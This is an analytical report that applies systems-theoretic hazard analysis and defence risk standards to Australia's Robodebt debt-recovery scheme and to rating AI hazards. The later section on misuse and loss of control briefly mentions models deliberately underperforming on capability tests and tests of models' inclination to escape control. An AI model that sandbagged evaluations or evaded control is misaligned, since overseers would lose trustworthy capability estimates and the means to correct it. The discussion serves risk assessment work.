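Suppose an agency like Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) wants to compare tax records with benefit records and recover overpayments. The system consists of the agency's software, staff, rules and hired debt collectors. The law, the employers and the recipients' circumstances belong to the environment. Four losses would matter:

- The agency takes money that a person does not owe.
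- A person becomes ill or dies from distress.
- The agency treats a person unlawfully.
- The agency misses real overpayments, so the public loses money.

The table links four hazards to these losses and derives both forms of constraint from each.

| Hazard | Possible losses | Constraint to prevent it | Constraint if it happens anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsupported debt:** the agency asserts or collects a debt its evidence does not support | Money wrongly taken; illness or death; unlawful treatment | The agency must not assert or collect a debt unless its evidence supports it | The agency must find the debt, stop collecting it and repay the money |
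| **No chance to contest:** the agency is taking money from someone who has had no workable chance to contest the debt | Money wrongly taken; illness or death; unlawful treatment | The agency must give people a workable chance to contest a debt before it takes their money | The agency must return the money until the person has had that chance |
| **Hardship:** the agency's demands leave a person without enough to live on | Illness or death | The agency must leave everyone it pursues with enough to live on | The agency must detect the hardship and suspend recovery |
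| **Missed overpayment:** the agency has left a real overpayment unrecovered | Loss of public money | The agency must recover every real overpayment | The agency must estimate how much it is missing and find out why |

The hazards of hardship and of having no chance to contest the debt can arise even when the person owes every dollar. An agency that fixed its income calculation could still ruin people by recovering real debts too fast.

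Some of the words need definitions, or they will be as hard to test as "extremely rare". The agency could define "supports" as requiring a record of what the person earned in each fortnight, or evidence that earnings were constant. This follows from the Federal Court's order on Robodebt, which allowed averaging only with additional evidence of that kind.

The analysts should also use a check based on Ladkin's counter model to see whether a loss can occur without any of the hazards in the table. One can occur if, for example, an employer's pay records list someone else's wages under a person's name. The evidence supports a debt, the agency explains how to contest it, and the person is confused but can afford to pay and does. The agency has taken money that the person did not owe, although none of the four hazards occurred. Any standard of evidence short of certainty leaves this gap, so the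 analysts should record it as a risk they have accepted.

Other analysts might divide the same problem differently. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) uses the example of a city's welfare-eligibility algorithm, and treats wrongful denial of benefits as the loss and the algorithm's opacity as a hazard. By Leveson and Thomas's criteria, opacity is closer to a cause than a hazard, because it is a property of one component. In the table above, it would be one reason a person has no workable chance to contest a debt.

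### Who needs to know what

In the second step, Leveson and Thomas assign each controller responsibilities, identify the information it needs to carry them out, and then look for feedback that could provide that information. For example, an aircraft's brake controller has to release and reapply the brakes in a skid, so it needs information about whether the aircraft is skidding, which wheel speeds can provide. The same reasoning works for an agency.

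| Controller | Responsibility | What it needs to know | Possible feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching software | Issue notices only for supported debts | Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | Payslips, bank statements, employers' pay records |
| Caseworkers | Withdraw wrong debts | What is wrong with a particular debt | Replies, phone calls, tribunal decisions |
| Collection unit | Suspend recovery that causes hardship | What the person has left to live on | Contact with the person, benefit records |
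| Managers | Change rules that produce wrong debts | How often debts are wrong, and why | Hand checks of a random sample, tribunal decisions |

The first row shows Robodebt's main flaw. The software needed fortnightly earnings, but its main source was a total for the year or for a period specified by an employer. Even correctly written software cannot recover 26 separate figures from their total. The second row shows another problem: the letters left out the phone number, which cut caseworkers off from people who could have told them what was wrong.

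### One action, four ways to be unsafe

According to Leveson and Thomas, a control action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller does not give it, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The table applies these four ways to the action "issue a debt notice". X, Y and Z stand for limits the agency would have to set.

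| Way of being unsafe | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Constraint on the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The matching software does not issue a notice when the evidence shows an overpayment | Missed overpayment | The matching software must issue a notice when the evidence shows an overpayment |
| Given | The matching software issues a notice when its only evidence of fortnightly income is an average over a longer period | Unsupported debt | The matching software must not issue a notice on the basis of such an average alone |
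| Given, but for too much | The matching software issues a notice for more than the evidence supports, such as when it has counted one job twice | Unsupported debt | The matching software must not demand more than the evidence supports |
| Too early | The matching software issues a notice that starts recovery before the person has received a request for information and had time to answer | No chance to contest | The matching software must not issue the notice until the agency has confirmed receipt and X days have passed |
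| Too late | The matching software issues a notice when the person can no longer get the records needed to answer it | No chance to contest | The matching software must issue the notice within Y months of the payment, or the agency must obtain the records itself |
| Continued too long | Does not apply to the notice. For collection: the collection unit keeps taking money after the person has contested the debt | No chance to contest | The collection unit must stop taking money within Z days of an objection |

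The last way applies only to actions that have a duration. A notice is sent once, so nobody can stop sending it too soon. Collection can go on for months, and it can stop too soon if the collection unit gives up before someone has repaid a real debt. An analyst could instead treat "start collecting" and "stop collecting" as two one-off actions. The danger would then be that the unit gives the stop command too late. Leveson and Thomas use the example of an aircraft's brakes to show that both descriptions cover the same problems.

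The agency's own advice helps determine Y. An agency that tells people to keep payslips for six months, as DHS did, should either set Y to at most six months or get the records from employers.

Leveson and Thomas do not accept an existing safeguard as a reason to remove an unsafe control action, because the safeguard may not work in the worst case. The averaging entry therefore stays in the table, even though people could correct their income online before the debt became final. The worst case was common in the 2015 pilots, where about 60 per cent of people never made contact. A safeguard can also be unsafe itself. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* includes among its unsafe actions an output check that suppresses correct answers. A debt check that blocked every notice would similarly lead to missed overpayments.

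Leveson and Thomas say their four categories provably cover every way an action can be unsafe. Analysts may still fail to think of every context. For example, someone who assumed that everybody earns a steady wage could complete the table and still leave out the row about averages.

### Two loss scenarios

Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons for an unsafe control action: the controller breaks down, it follows a bad decision rule, another controller gives it an unsafe instruction, or its process model is wrong. They also warn against listing isolated factors such as "missing data" or "wrong address". Losses often come from a combination of factors, so a scenario should describe how they combine.

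In the averaging scenario, a person works for the first half of the tax year, loses the job and claims benefit for the second half. The employer reports one total for the year. The agency asks the person to explain a mismatch and gets no answer. The matching software spreads the total evenly over the year, so its process model shows earnings in fortnights when the person earned nothing. The software then issues a notice, and the agency thereby asserts a debt that its evidence does not support.

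The analyst then asks why the process model was wrong. Leveson and Thomas mention controllers that assume a default value when feedback does not arrive. Robodebt used two such defaults. It replaced the missing fortnightly figures with an average. It also took a person's silence to mean that they had declared their income incorrectly, as Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* describes. The royal commission's report, which the campaign site Self-Employed Australia quotes, identifies a third assumption in DHS's internal legal advice. The lawyers seem to have assumed that if averaging produced a debt, the person must have failed to report a change in income, which could justify a penalty.

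The analyst also asks why nobody corrected the model. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite numerous tribunal decisions against averaging, and that DHS applied those decisions only to the individual debts. These causes need different remedies. The agency needs a source of fortnightly earnings data, a ban on treating silence as evidence, and a manager responsible for suspending any rule that a tribunal rejects.

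In another scenario, which involves no averaging, a person really was overpaid, and the agency has the employer's pay records to prove it. The agency writes to ask for the person's side before collecting, but the letter goes to an address the person left three years ago. No reply comes, and the agency takes the person's tax refund. Sending the letter was the right action at the right time, but the person never received it and so had no chance to contest the debt or arrange to repay it slowly. Many people whom Robodebt pursued had moved and first heard of their debt from a collector. This is why the constraint on timing requires the agency to confirm that the person received the request, not just that the request was posted.

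### When constraints conflict

"The agency must not assert or collect a debt unless its evidence supports it" and "The agency must recover every real overpayment" cannot always both hold. Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, gives a formal test for such conflicts. For an action *a* by a given controller in a context *c*, let

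- HP(H, a, c) mean that providing the action leads to hazard H
- HNP(H, a, c) mean that not providing it leads to hazard H
- R(a, c) mean that the rules require the controller to provide the action.

Safe rules have to satisfy two conditions for every hazard:

HP(H, a, c) ⇒ not R(a, c)

HNP(H, a, c) ⇒ R(a, c)

If providing the action in a given context leads to one hazard and not providing it leads to another, R would have to be both true and false, so no safe rule exists for that context. Software can search for these cases. For a debt notice, checking four contexts is enough to find the conflict.

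| Does the evidence support a debt? | Was the person really overpaid? | If the agency issues a notice | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No hazard | Missed overpayment |
| Yes | No | No listed hazard, but the person may lose money | No hazard |
| No | Yes | **Unsupported debt** | **Missed overpayment** |
| No | No | Unsupported debt | No hazard |

The conflict arises when someone was overpaid but the agency lacks the evidence to show it. The agency has the same evidence about people who owe nothing, so it cannot tell the two groups apart. Suppose 1,000 people have a mismatch and no further evidence, and 300 of them were overpaid. The agency would miss 300 overpayments if it pursued nobody and falsely accuse 700 people if it pursued everybody.

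Designers can settle the conflict by ranking the hazards and accepting the lesser one. Thomas allows this in some cases but considers it generally unacceptable to design a system that deliberately causes a hazard. He thinks the best solutions usually involve changing the design. Here, the agency can add the option of looking for evidence, rather than only issuing a notice or doing nothing. Before Robodebt, DHS officers did this by opening a file and asking the employer for pay records.

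The objection to this option is that officers would have taken too long to review every file. They handled about 20,000 a year, so they would have needed about 43 years for the 866,857 possible overpayments in the first plan. But a mismatch did not necessarily mean an overpayment. According to the commission's report, as quoted by Self-Employed Australia, the files officers had already reviewed for each of those years had probably yielded most of the overpayments. The agency would therefore have missed much less by leaving the remaining files alone than the number of mismatches suggested.

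Some ranking is still necessary, since no agency can investigate everything. A defensible choice is to put preventing unsupported debts above preventing missed overpayments. An unsupported debt can lead to three of the four losses, including death, while a missed overpayment costs only money. All taxpayers also share that cost, whereas an unsupported debt falls on one person who may be poor. The constraint on recovery would then read: "The agency must recover every overpayment that its evidence supports, and must seek more evidence where the likely overpayment is worth the cost." Anyone who thinks this is too lenient on fraud can argue for a larger investigation budget without giving up the rule about evidence.

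Leveson's work on TCAS shows one way to make such a choice openly. As an experiment, Leveson later wrote part of a TCAS specification that lists the device's limitations. One is that TCAS gives no protection against aircraft without working transponders, the radio devices that report an aircraft's identity and altitude. An agency could publish a similar entry: "This scheme does not recover overpayments when the only evidence is a yearly total." Taxpayers could then object to the lost money, and Parliament could decide to pay for more officers or require employers to report pay every fortnight. Robodebt made the opposite choice through a default in its software.

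Thomas has a similar test for an action that is hazardous but necessary to achieve one of the system's goals. If a scheme can meet its savings target only by sending notices without evidence, the test detects this before any are sent. The agency then has to lower the target or find the money elsewhere, because the rule about evidence limits how it may pursue a goal such as saving money.

### How much of this is hindsight?

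Deriving a constraint against averaging is easy after a royal commission has explained what averaging did. A fair test is to identify which parts of the derivation needed only information that officials had when they designed the scheme. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that analysts can use STPA early to shape a design or later to examine a system in use. Leveson and Thomas say that analysts can start with just one controller, one control action and one controlled process. DHS had more than that by June 2014, when an internal minute set out the essential features of what became Robodebt, according to the legal magazine LSJ.

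The facts needed for this analysis were available from the start. The Social Security Act already based benefits on income in each fortnight, and DHS had used tax data for years and knew that it covered longer periods. These two facts are enough to derive the hazard of an unsupported debt, the gap in the software's feedback and the constraint against relying on an average. Working out the example of a person who works for half the year takes only arithmetic. The conflict with missed overpayments was also predictable, because officers already knew from their files that a mismatch might have an innocent explanation.

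Before the main rollout, the 2015 pilots had shown how few people made contact, so the scenario about silence was more than a theoretical possibility. The Department of Social Services also had legal advice from November 2014 against averaging, but LSJ reports that the commission found no evidence that this advice reached DHS at the time. An analysis by DHS alone might therefore have missed it. Modelling the control structure could have helped by prompting analysts to ask which department was responsible for checking the scheme against the Act.

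The tribunal decisions against averaging came after the scheme began, so a design analysis could not have included DHS's response to them. Analysts could still have asked in general terms what the agency would do if a tribunal rejected one of its rules. The loss "illness or death from distress" also partly reflects hindsight. Officials could have foreseen hardship among poor people who received large, unexpected demands, but they might not have thought of suicide. Without this loss, the table would give no basis for the hardship constraint, but it would still support the constraint against unsupported debts, which also protects people from losing money and being treated unlawfully.

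Hindsight also affects what an analyst chooses to examine. This derivation follows one action and two scenarios, whereas a team in 2014 would have had to examine dozens of actions without knowing which one mattered. Leveson and Thomas offer some evidence that STPA works without hindsight. In some comparisons of methods, analysts studied systems that had already had an accident they didn't know about, and only those using STPA found the cause. But Leveson and Thomas are promoting their own method, and their handbook gives no details of these comparisons. Researchers could run a similar blind test on a benefits scheme by removing the names from the 2014 proposal, giving it to analysts who have never heard of Robodebt, and seeing whether they write a constraint against averaging.

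## Rating hazards when software has no failure rate

Ranking unsupported debts above missed overpayments accounts for the severity of each hazard but not how often it will occur. Engineers usually combine the two in a risk matrix, a table with severity along one side and probability along the other. This works for pumps and valves because engineers can measure how often they fail. A program that gets the same case wrong every time has no such failure rate, so standards writers have looked for a substitute for probability.

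### The risk matrix

The Department of Defense sets out one such matrix in MIL-STD-882E. An accident is Catastrophic if, for example, it could kill someone or cost at least US$10 million. It is Critical if it could leave someone with a permanent partial disability or cost at least US$1 million. It is Marginal if it could cause an injury that makes someone miss a day of work, or cost at least US$100,000, and Negligible below that. Probability ratings run from Frequent to Improbable, and Improbable generally means less than one in a million.

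| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Suppose a worn seal on a pump could release a gas that kills someone. The manufacturer has thousands of these pumps in service and knows from repair records how often the seals leak. If a fatal leak is Remote, the risk is Serious. A better seal that makes it Improbable lowers the risk to Medium. To lower the risk further, the designers have to remove the hazard, for example by using a harmless gas. The department does not accept that warnings, training or protective equipment eliminate a hazard.

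The matrix is coarse, and its ratings do not measure expected harm. An accident that would cost US$10 million and has a one in two million chance of happening is rated Medium, although its expected cost is US$5. An accident that would cost US$90,000 and has a one in 500 chance of happening has an expected cost of US$180, but it is rated Low if the analyst classes its probability as Occasional. Someone who especially wants to avoid the largest accidents may be happy with that order.

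### Why design errors do not fit

Whether a particular seal leaks this year is largely a matter of chance. Past leaks are a good guide to future ones as long as the seals and their use stay the same. A second seal behind the first also makes a leak less likely, because the two rarely wear out at the same time.

Design errors cause systematic failures rather than random ones. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), defines a systematic failure as one that follows deterministically from its cause. Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or something similar can eliminate it. According to the report, functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective functions such as automatic shut-offs, concentrated on random hardware failures until software took over many of these functions,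 and then turned to systematic failures.

Robodebt's averaging was a design error of this sort, made in the specification. It would produce the same false debt every time it assessed a person who worked half the year, but would never produce one for someone with steady earnings. Checking the result with a second copy of the program would not reveal the error, because the copy would produce the same false debt. The software has an error rate across everyone it assesses, but that rate depends on how many of them have uneven earnings.

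### Control in place of probability

The Department of Defense accepts that the probability of a software function failing is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot come from historical data. Analysts instead look at how much control the software has. *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012), a talk from the year the department published the standard, describes the steps. The analyst takes a hazard's severity, assigns the software to a control category, and combines the two into a software criticality index. The index determines how thoroughly developers must analyse and test the software.

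The first two columns of the table below summarise the standard. The other columns apply it to the chemical reactor and the debt scheme from the derivation of safety constraints.

| Control category | What the software does | Reactor | Benefit debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no possibility of safe intervention | Opens the catalyst valve, and nothing else can stop the reaction in time | Raises and collects debts without a dependable check |
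| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or shows information that an operator must act on immediately | Opens the valve, but a separate temperature cut-off can stop the reaction | Raises debts, but an independent officer can stop a wrong one before collection |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with independent backups for each hazard | Asks an operator to open the valve, with several independent cut-offs | Proposes a debt, which an officer must prove from pay records and a second officer must confirm |
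| 4. Influential | Informs safety-related decisions, but nobody has to act on the information to avoid an accident | Charts past temperatures for planning maintenance | Suggests which files officers should open first |
| 5. No safety impact | None of these | Prints the staff rota | Prints the office calendar |

The next table gives the index for each combination of category and severity.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
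|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At an index of 1, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. At 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at 3 the design analysis as well. An index of 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and an index of 5 requires nothing.

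The department stresses that the index is not a rating of risk. The analyst uses it as one only if the developers skip the work, recording the software's contribution to risk as High for an index of 1, Serious for 2, Medium for 3 and Low for 4. The programme manager must then decide whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal acceptance of the risk.

Overheating in the reactor could kill someone, so its severity is Catastrophic. Software that opens the catalyst valve on its own gets an index of 1. Adding a temperature cut-off moves the software to category 2 but leaves the index at 1. The index falls to 2 only when an operator has to complete each command and there are independent backups. The programmers' workload therefore depends partly on equipment that other people design.

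Robodebt is harder to rate. The department's definition of monetary loss covers items such as repairs, clean-up, injuries and fines, but does not mention money wrongly taken from members of the public. If an analyst counts that money anyway, one false debt of A$5,200 is Negligible, so even autonomous software gets an index of 4. But the A$751 million that the government collected is far above the Catastrophic threshold, and a single suicide is also Catastrophic. The program could therefore need either a few safety tests or the full set of analyses, depending on whether the analyst rates one debt or the whole scheme. Rating the whole scheme is better, because that is what the agency was choosing.

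The control categories also need adapting. Robodebt did not control any hardware, so a literal reader could put it in category 5 and do no safety analysis. Replacing "hardware" with "payments" puts Robodebt in category 1, because the chance to object online was not a dependable safeguard. The manual process before Robodebt fits category 3 or 4. With a severity of Catastrophic, removing the officers would have changed the index from 2 or 3 to 1, and the department would have had to spend some of the savings on checking the software.

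The most useful part of that checking would have been the requirements analysis, which an index of 1, 2 or 3 always requires. During that analysis, somebody could have compared the rules with the Social Security Act, although they might still have missed the problem, as the Ombudsman did when reviewing the rules.

The category also has to reflect what staff actually do. In the fraud-score example, the officers have time to clear only 14 of the 21 honest people they see each day. The agency's diagram would put the software in category 3, but for the other seven it is effectively in category 1.

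### The revision of MIL-STD-882E

These categories were written for conventional software. Green (2023) noted in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, a talk giving the speaker's own views, that MIL-STD-882E had no guidance on AI or machine learning. The Air Force had drafted a successor, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021, and its cover letter called the existing guidance on both "woefully lacking". The draft was to include a separate criticality index for AI, but that part was unfinished.

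The Pentagon then set up a working group to decide what to do with the standard. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (October 2024) reported that the group's technical team had found 62 gaps. The group could still recommend revising the standard or replacing it with one from outside the department. If it chose revision, the Air Force would publish 882F and then plan 882G. The only update to 882E by October 2024 was Change 1, issued in September 2023 as part of a plan to reduce harm to civilians.

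The revision does not seem to have replaced the old standard yet. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP*, a safety publication dated 1 May 2026, still refers to MIL-STD-882E. According to AcqNotes, a website about defence purchasing, analysts must assess hazards from AI and autonomous weapons as part of the standard's process. But this requirement is of limited help without an agreed way to rate those hazards.

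### Measuring a learned model's errors

Learned models seem to make it possible to rate hazards by probability again, because developers can run a model on thousands of cases with known answers and count its mistakes, much as a manufacturer counts leaking seals.

An error rate means little without the number of decisions. If an agency makes 500,000 decisions a year with a model that is 99 per cent accurate, 5,000 of them are wrong. Even a perfect test result leaves room for many errors. Let p be the share of cases the model gets wrong. The chance of seeing no errors in n independent test cases is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For 3,000 cases, the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent is

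p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

A developer who finds no errors in 3,000 cases can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1 per cent. At 500,000 decisions a year, that still allows up to about 500 wrong ones. The limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of cases tested without an error, so the agency would need about 300,000 such cases to bring the limit down to five wrong decisions a year.

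Some failure rates are too low to verify by testing. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the American aviation rule that failures which prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the same formula, a test would need about three billion hours without such a failure, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Engineers have to calculate a rate that low from the failure rates of the parts, and the accuracy of the result depends on their assumptions about how the parts fail together.

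### When a test result does not carry over

The formula for test cases also assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the 3,000 cases come from 30 employers, with 100 cases each, and the model goes wrong whenever an employer's pay records have an unusual format. The test then amounts to 30 independent trials. With 30 in place of 3,000, the formula gives a limit of about 9.5 per cent, so nearly one employer in ten could have a format that the model misreads. If the employers are about the same size, that limit allows some 47,500 wrong decisions a year instead of 500.

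The "known answers" used to test software can contain the same error as the software. If officials had tested Robodebt on debts that other staff had worked out by averaging, the software would have scored 100 per cent, no matter how many cases they used.

A change in the population can also make a good test result misleading. Suppose a model is wrong about 0.1 per cent of people with steady earnings and 5 per cent of people with uneven earnings. If one person in ten in the test has uneven earnings, the overall error rate is 0.59 per cent, or 2,950 wrong decisions out of 500,000. If the agency then extends the same model, unchanged, to a programme where four in ten have uneven earnings, the rate rises to 2.06 per cent, or 10,300 wrong decisions out of 500,000.

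People sometimes change their behavior in response to the system. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that detects phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords. Attackers learn from their first 100 failed attempts when they design the next one, so a failure rate based on those 100 would understate the danger.

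Finally, an error rate counts all errors equally. Suppose one benefits model makes 5,000 errors a year, of which 4,990 delay a payment by a day and 10 stop a payment that someone needs for rent. Another makes 2,000 errors, but 400 of them stop a payment needed for rent. The second model is more accurate, at 99.6 per cent against 99 per cent, but makes 40 times as many serious errors.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of the AI safety benchmarks it surveyed relied mainly or entirely on pass–fail proportions. They typically had no confidence intervals and did not account for changes in the kind of input. Models that refused similar shares of harmful requests could differ by a factor of ten or more in estimated real-world exposure.

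Measured error rates are still useful evidence. If an agency knows its model is wrong about 5 per cent of people with uneven earnings, it can send all of that group's cases to an officer. But the rate applies only to a particular model, population and kind of error, and the agency has to measure it again when any of them changes.

### What TR 5469 offers

TR 5469 applies this kind of reasoning to AI in safety functions, such as a camera system that stops a machine when someone gets too close. When it came out in 2024, the established functional-safety standards did not cover AI, and some prohibited it. The full text is also available in an identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

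The report classifies AI in two ways. One is by its role:

- **A1 and A2:** the AI is part of the safety-related system. In A1 it can make automated decisions, and in A2 it cannot, for example because it only does diagnostics.
- **B1 and B2:** developers use the AI only while building the system, with the same distinction about automated decisions.
- **C:** the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
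- **D:** the AI is isolated so well that it cannot affect the safety function.

The second classification is by how well engineers can assure the model's safety. Existing standards are enough for Class I, which can include a simple formula whose parameters an engineer has chosen. Class II needs additional methods, and engineers know of suitable ones, but they know of no adequate methods for Class III. Deep-learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III. A Class III model is acceptable only in role D, where its behaviour doesn't matter to safety. MIL-STD-882E's index always leads to a list of tasks, whereas this scheme can lead to the conclusion that nobody yet knows how to make a proposed use safe.

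For learned models in Class II, developers check that the test data include every dangerous scenario they have identified and cover the reasonable variations of each. They also check that the cases are numerous and diverse enough, and that small changes in the input do not change the results. A debt model would need separate tests for people who changed jobs, worked for half the year or had an employer with unusual records. Otherwise, it could get a perfect overall score on test data that included none of these people.

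ISO and IEC do not consider accuracy sufficient for safety, because a single figure can hide the errors that matter most. They also recommend monitoring performance in use, since the environment may come to differ from the training data. Both are sensible responses to the problems above, but TR 5469 defines harm much as the 1999 edition of Guide 51 does. That definition leaves out most losses from a wrong debt or a refused loan.

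TR 5469 mainly describes problems and possible solutions, whereas its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, engineers are meant to use Part 1 alongside existing functional-safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, describes the document as applying to all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning. DIN still listed Part 1 as a project in May 2026. Part 3, which will give examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

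### The dispute over probabilistic risk analysis

Probabilistic risk analysis estimates the chance of a whole accident, as in a fault tree, rather than only measuring one model's errors. Leveson has long argued against relying on such estimates. Green reproduces Dobbe's table of Leveson's lessons, one of which is that probabilistic methods do not guarantee safety.

A calculation can include only what the analysts have thought of. No part of the Mars Polar Lander broke, so a tree of component failures would have had no branch for its loss. Even for hardware, the result can be far off, as it was for the lithium-ion aircraft battery. A slide presentation from AVIATE (2024) similarly lists software, new designs and human error in complex systems as things that probabilistic analysis cannot handle, and cites two evaluations, from the 1980s and 2002, for the claim that the results are unreliable.

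Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk, give four reasons to use numbers anyway. Numbers make it easier to compare one risk with another, or with the benefits of a technology. They help analysts identify the steps where AI adds most to the danger. Analysts can check them against new data and see where more research would help most. Analysts can also state how uncertain the numbers are.

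Murray and colleagues, also at SaferAI, add that numerical predictions can be proved wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the damage stays the same, somebody has to re-examine the model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

Both sides have a point, because they are mostly talking about different uses. The objections are strongest when someone offers a number as proof of safety, and weaker when an agency uses one to decide where to send its next ten officers, since even a rough estimate may be better than none for that. Touzet and colleagues themselves say that quantitative estimates are not necessarily more accurate than other kinds, and warn that people give too much weight to numbers that look precise.

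They also found that all five industries they examined, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, combine fixed requirements for unacceptable events with probabilities for other risks. A benefits agency could likewise forbid debts based only on an average, even if they would rarely be wrong, and use error rates to decide how many of the remaining cases to check by hand.

### Misuse and loss of control

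The most detailed recent efforts to quantify AI risk concern people who use AI for cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues describe a specific kind of attack, then estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They make these four estimates first without AI and then with it, and multiply each set to get the expected damage.

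Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 groups each attempt five attacks a year. An attacker has to break in, spread through the network and get the victim to pay, and the chances of these steps succeeding are 30, 50 and 20 per cent respectively. The chance of the whole attack succeeding is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 3 per cent, so about 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. At US$2 million each, the damage is US$60 million a year. If AI raises the chance of breaking in to 45 per cent, the damage rises to US$90 million. Murray and colleagues use ranges instead of single values and simulate many combinations to get a range of results.

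There is little historical data on harm from AI, so the estimates come largely from experts. They consider how a model that could solve a given benchmark task could help an attacker. One risk model can take them up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also tried using language models in their place. The language models gave considerably lower estimates than the human experts of how much an AI that had mastered the benchmark would help attackers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack and estimates that AI makes attacks more effective, faster and able to reach more targets.

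Murray and colleagues acknowledge their method's weak points. A higher chance of success would probably attract more attackers, which the method does not yet take into account. With 300 groups instead of 200, the damage in the example would be US$135 million. The method also probably underestimates very rare, very large losses. If the tests understate what an AI model can do, perhaps because the model deliberately performs badly, every estimate based on them will be too low. As with the 30 employers, nine risk models do not provide nine independent checks if they share a faulty input.

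Whether the method could work for loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, is disputed. Murray and colleagues expect it to, though they have not tested this, because such a scenario also has an actor, a sequence of steps and measurable harm. They make no such claim for harms like bias. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which has a co-author from SaferAI, takes the opposite view for three reasons:

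- There is no established way to divide loss of control into steps that analysts can quantify. Cyberattacks have a standard catalogue of techniques.
- No catastrophic loss of control has happened, so there is no historical rate.
- Tests of how inclined a model is to escape control are too immature to supply reliable figures.

The lack of past cases is a serious obstacle. Ten years without a catastrophe would rule out only annual probabilities above about 26 per cent, and even that assumes the risk was the same each year, which is implausible when the AI systems keep changing. Experts could estimate the probability instead, but *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that they disagree on how likely loss of control is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that the limits of expert estimates for advanced AI have been little studied.

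Some researchers use broad bands of risk in place of exact probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes one such method, in which assessors also record their assumptions. Bands reflect uncertainty better, but they do not help with scenarios that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that estimating expected loss requires some idea of how large the loss would be if the event occurred, which is hard to form when nobody can describe the event.

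A developer can still rate the hazard by its severity and how much control the software has, as MIL-STD-882E does. An AI agent whose changes to the company's code take effect before anyone can intervene would be in category 1. If each change needed a person's approval and had to pass several independent checks, the agent would be closer to category 3. Severity is Catastrophic in both cases, so the index would be 1 or 2, and the developer would not need to estimate a probability. Both indices require an analysis of the software's design, which is difficult for a neural network because its behaviour comes mostly from numbers set in training that no engineer can read as a design.

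## Turning safety constraints into rules that software can enforce

An agency's software cannot enforce this constraint as the analysts wrote it: "The agency must not assert or collect a debt unless its evidence supports it." A program can only compare stored values, so someone has to replace "supports" with a condition on those values, and that condition rarely means quite the same thing.

Some safety constraints are easy to turn into rules that software can enforce. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes explicit constraints, which a computer can check with a formula, from implicit ones, which have no accurate formula and must be judged by a learned function. For example, "the debt is no more than A$5,000" is an explicit constraint. Checking an implicit constraint such as "the letter does not frighten people" requires a model that judges letters, and it will sometimes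 be wrong.

### From a sentence to a check

Suppose DHS had programmed its software to issue a debt notice only if the file contained an income figure for every fortnight. Robodebt would have passed this check every time, because averaging produced a figure for each fortnight. Completeness is easy to check but is a poor guide to whether the evidence is reliable.

A better check looks at where each figure came from. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, write rules of this kind for AI agents. In one example, an airline requires its agent to base refunds on the customer's reservation. The formula requires that for every refund, the agent has looked up the same reservation and derived the amount from the result. A similar rule for debts could read:

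For every notice *n* and every fortnight *f* it covers, there is a pay record *r* such that

- *r* belongs to the person named in *n*
- *r* shows income earned in *f*
- the income figure for *f* comes from *r*.

This rule blocks averaging. Unfortunately, it also blocks lawful debts that combine an average with evidence of constant earnings.

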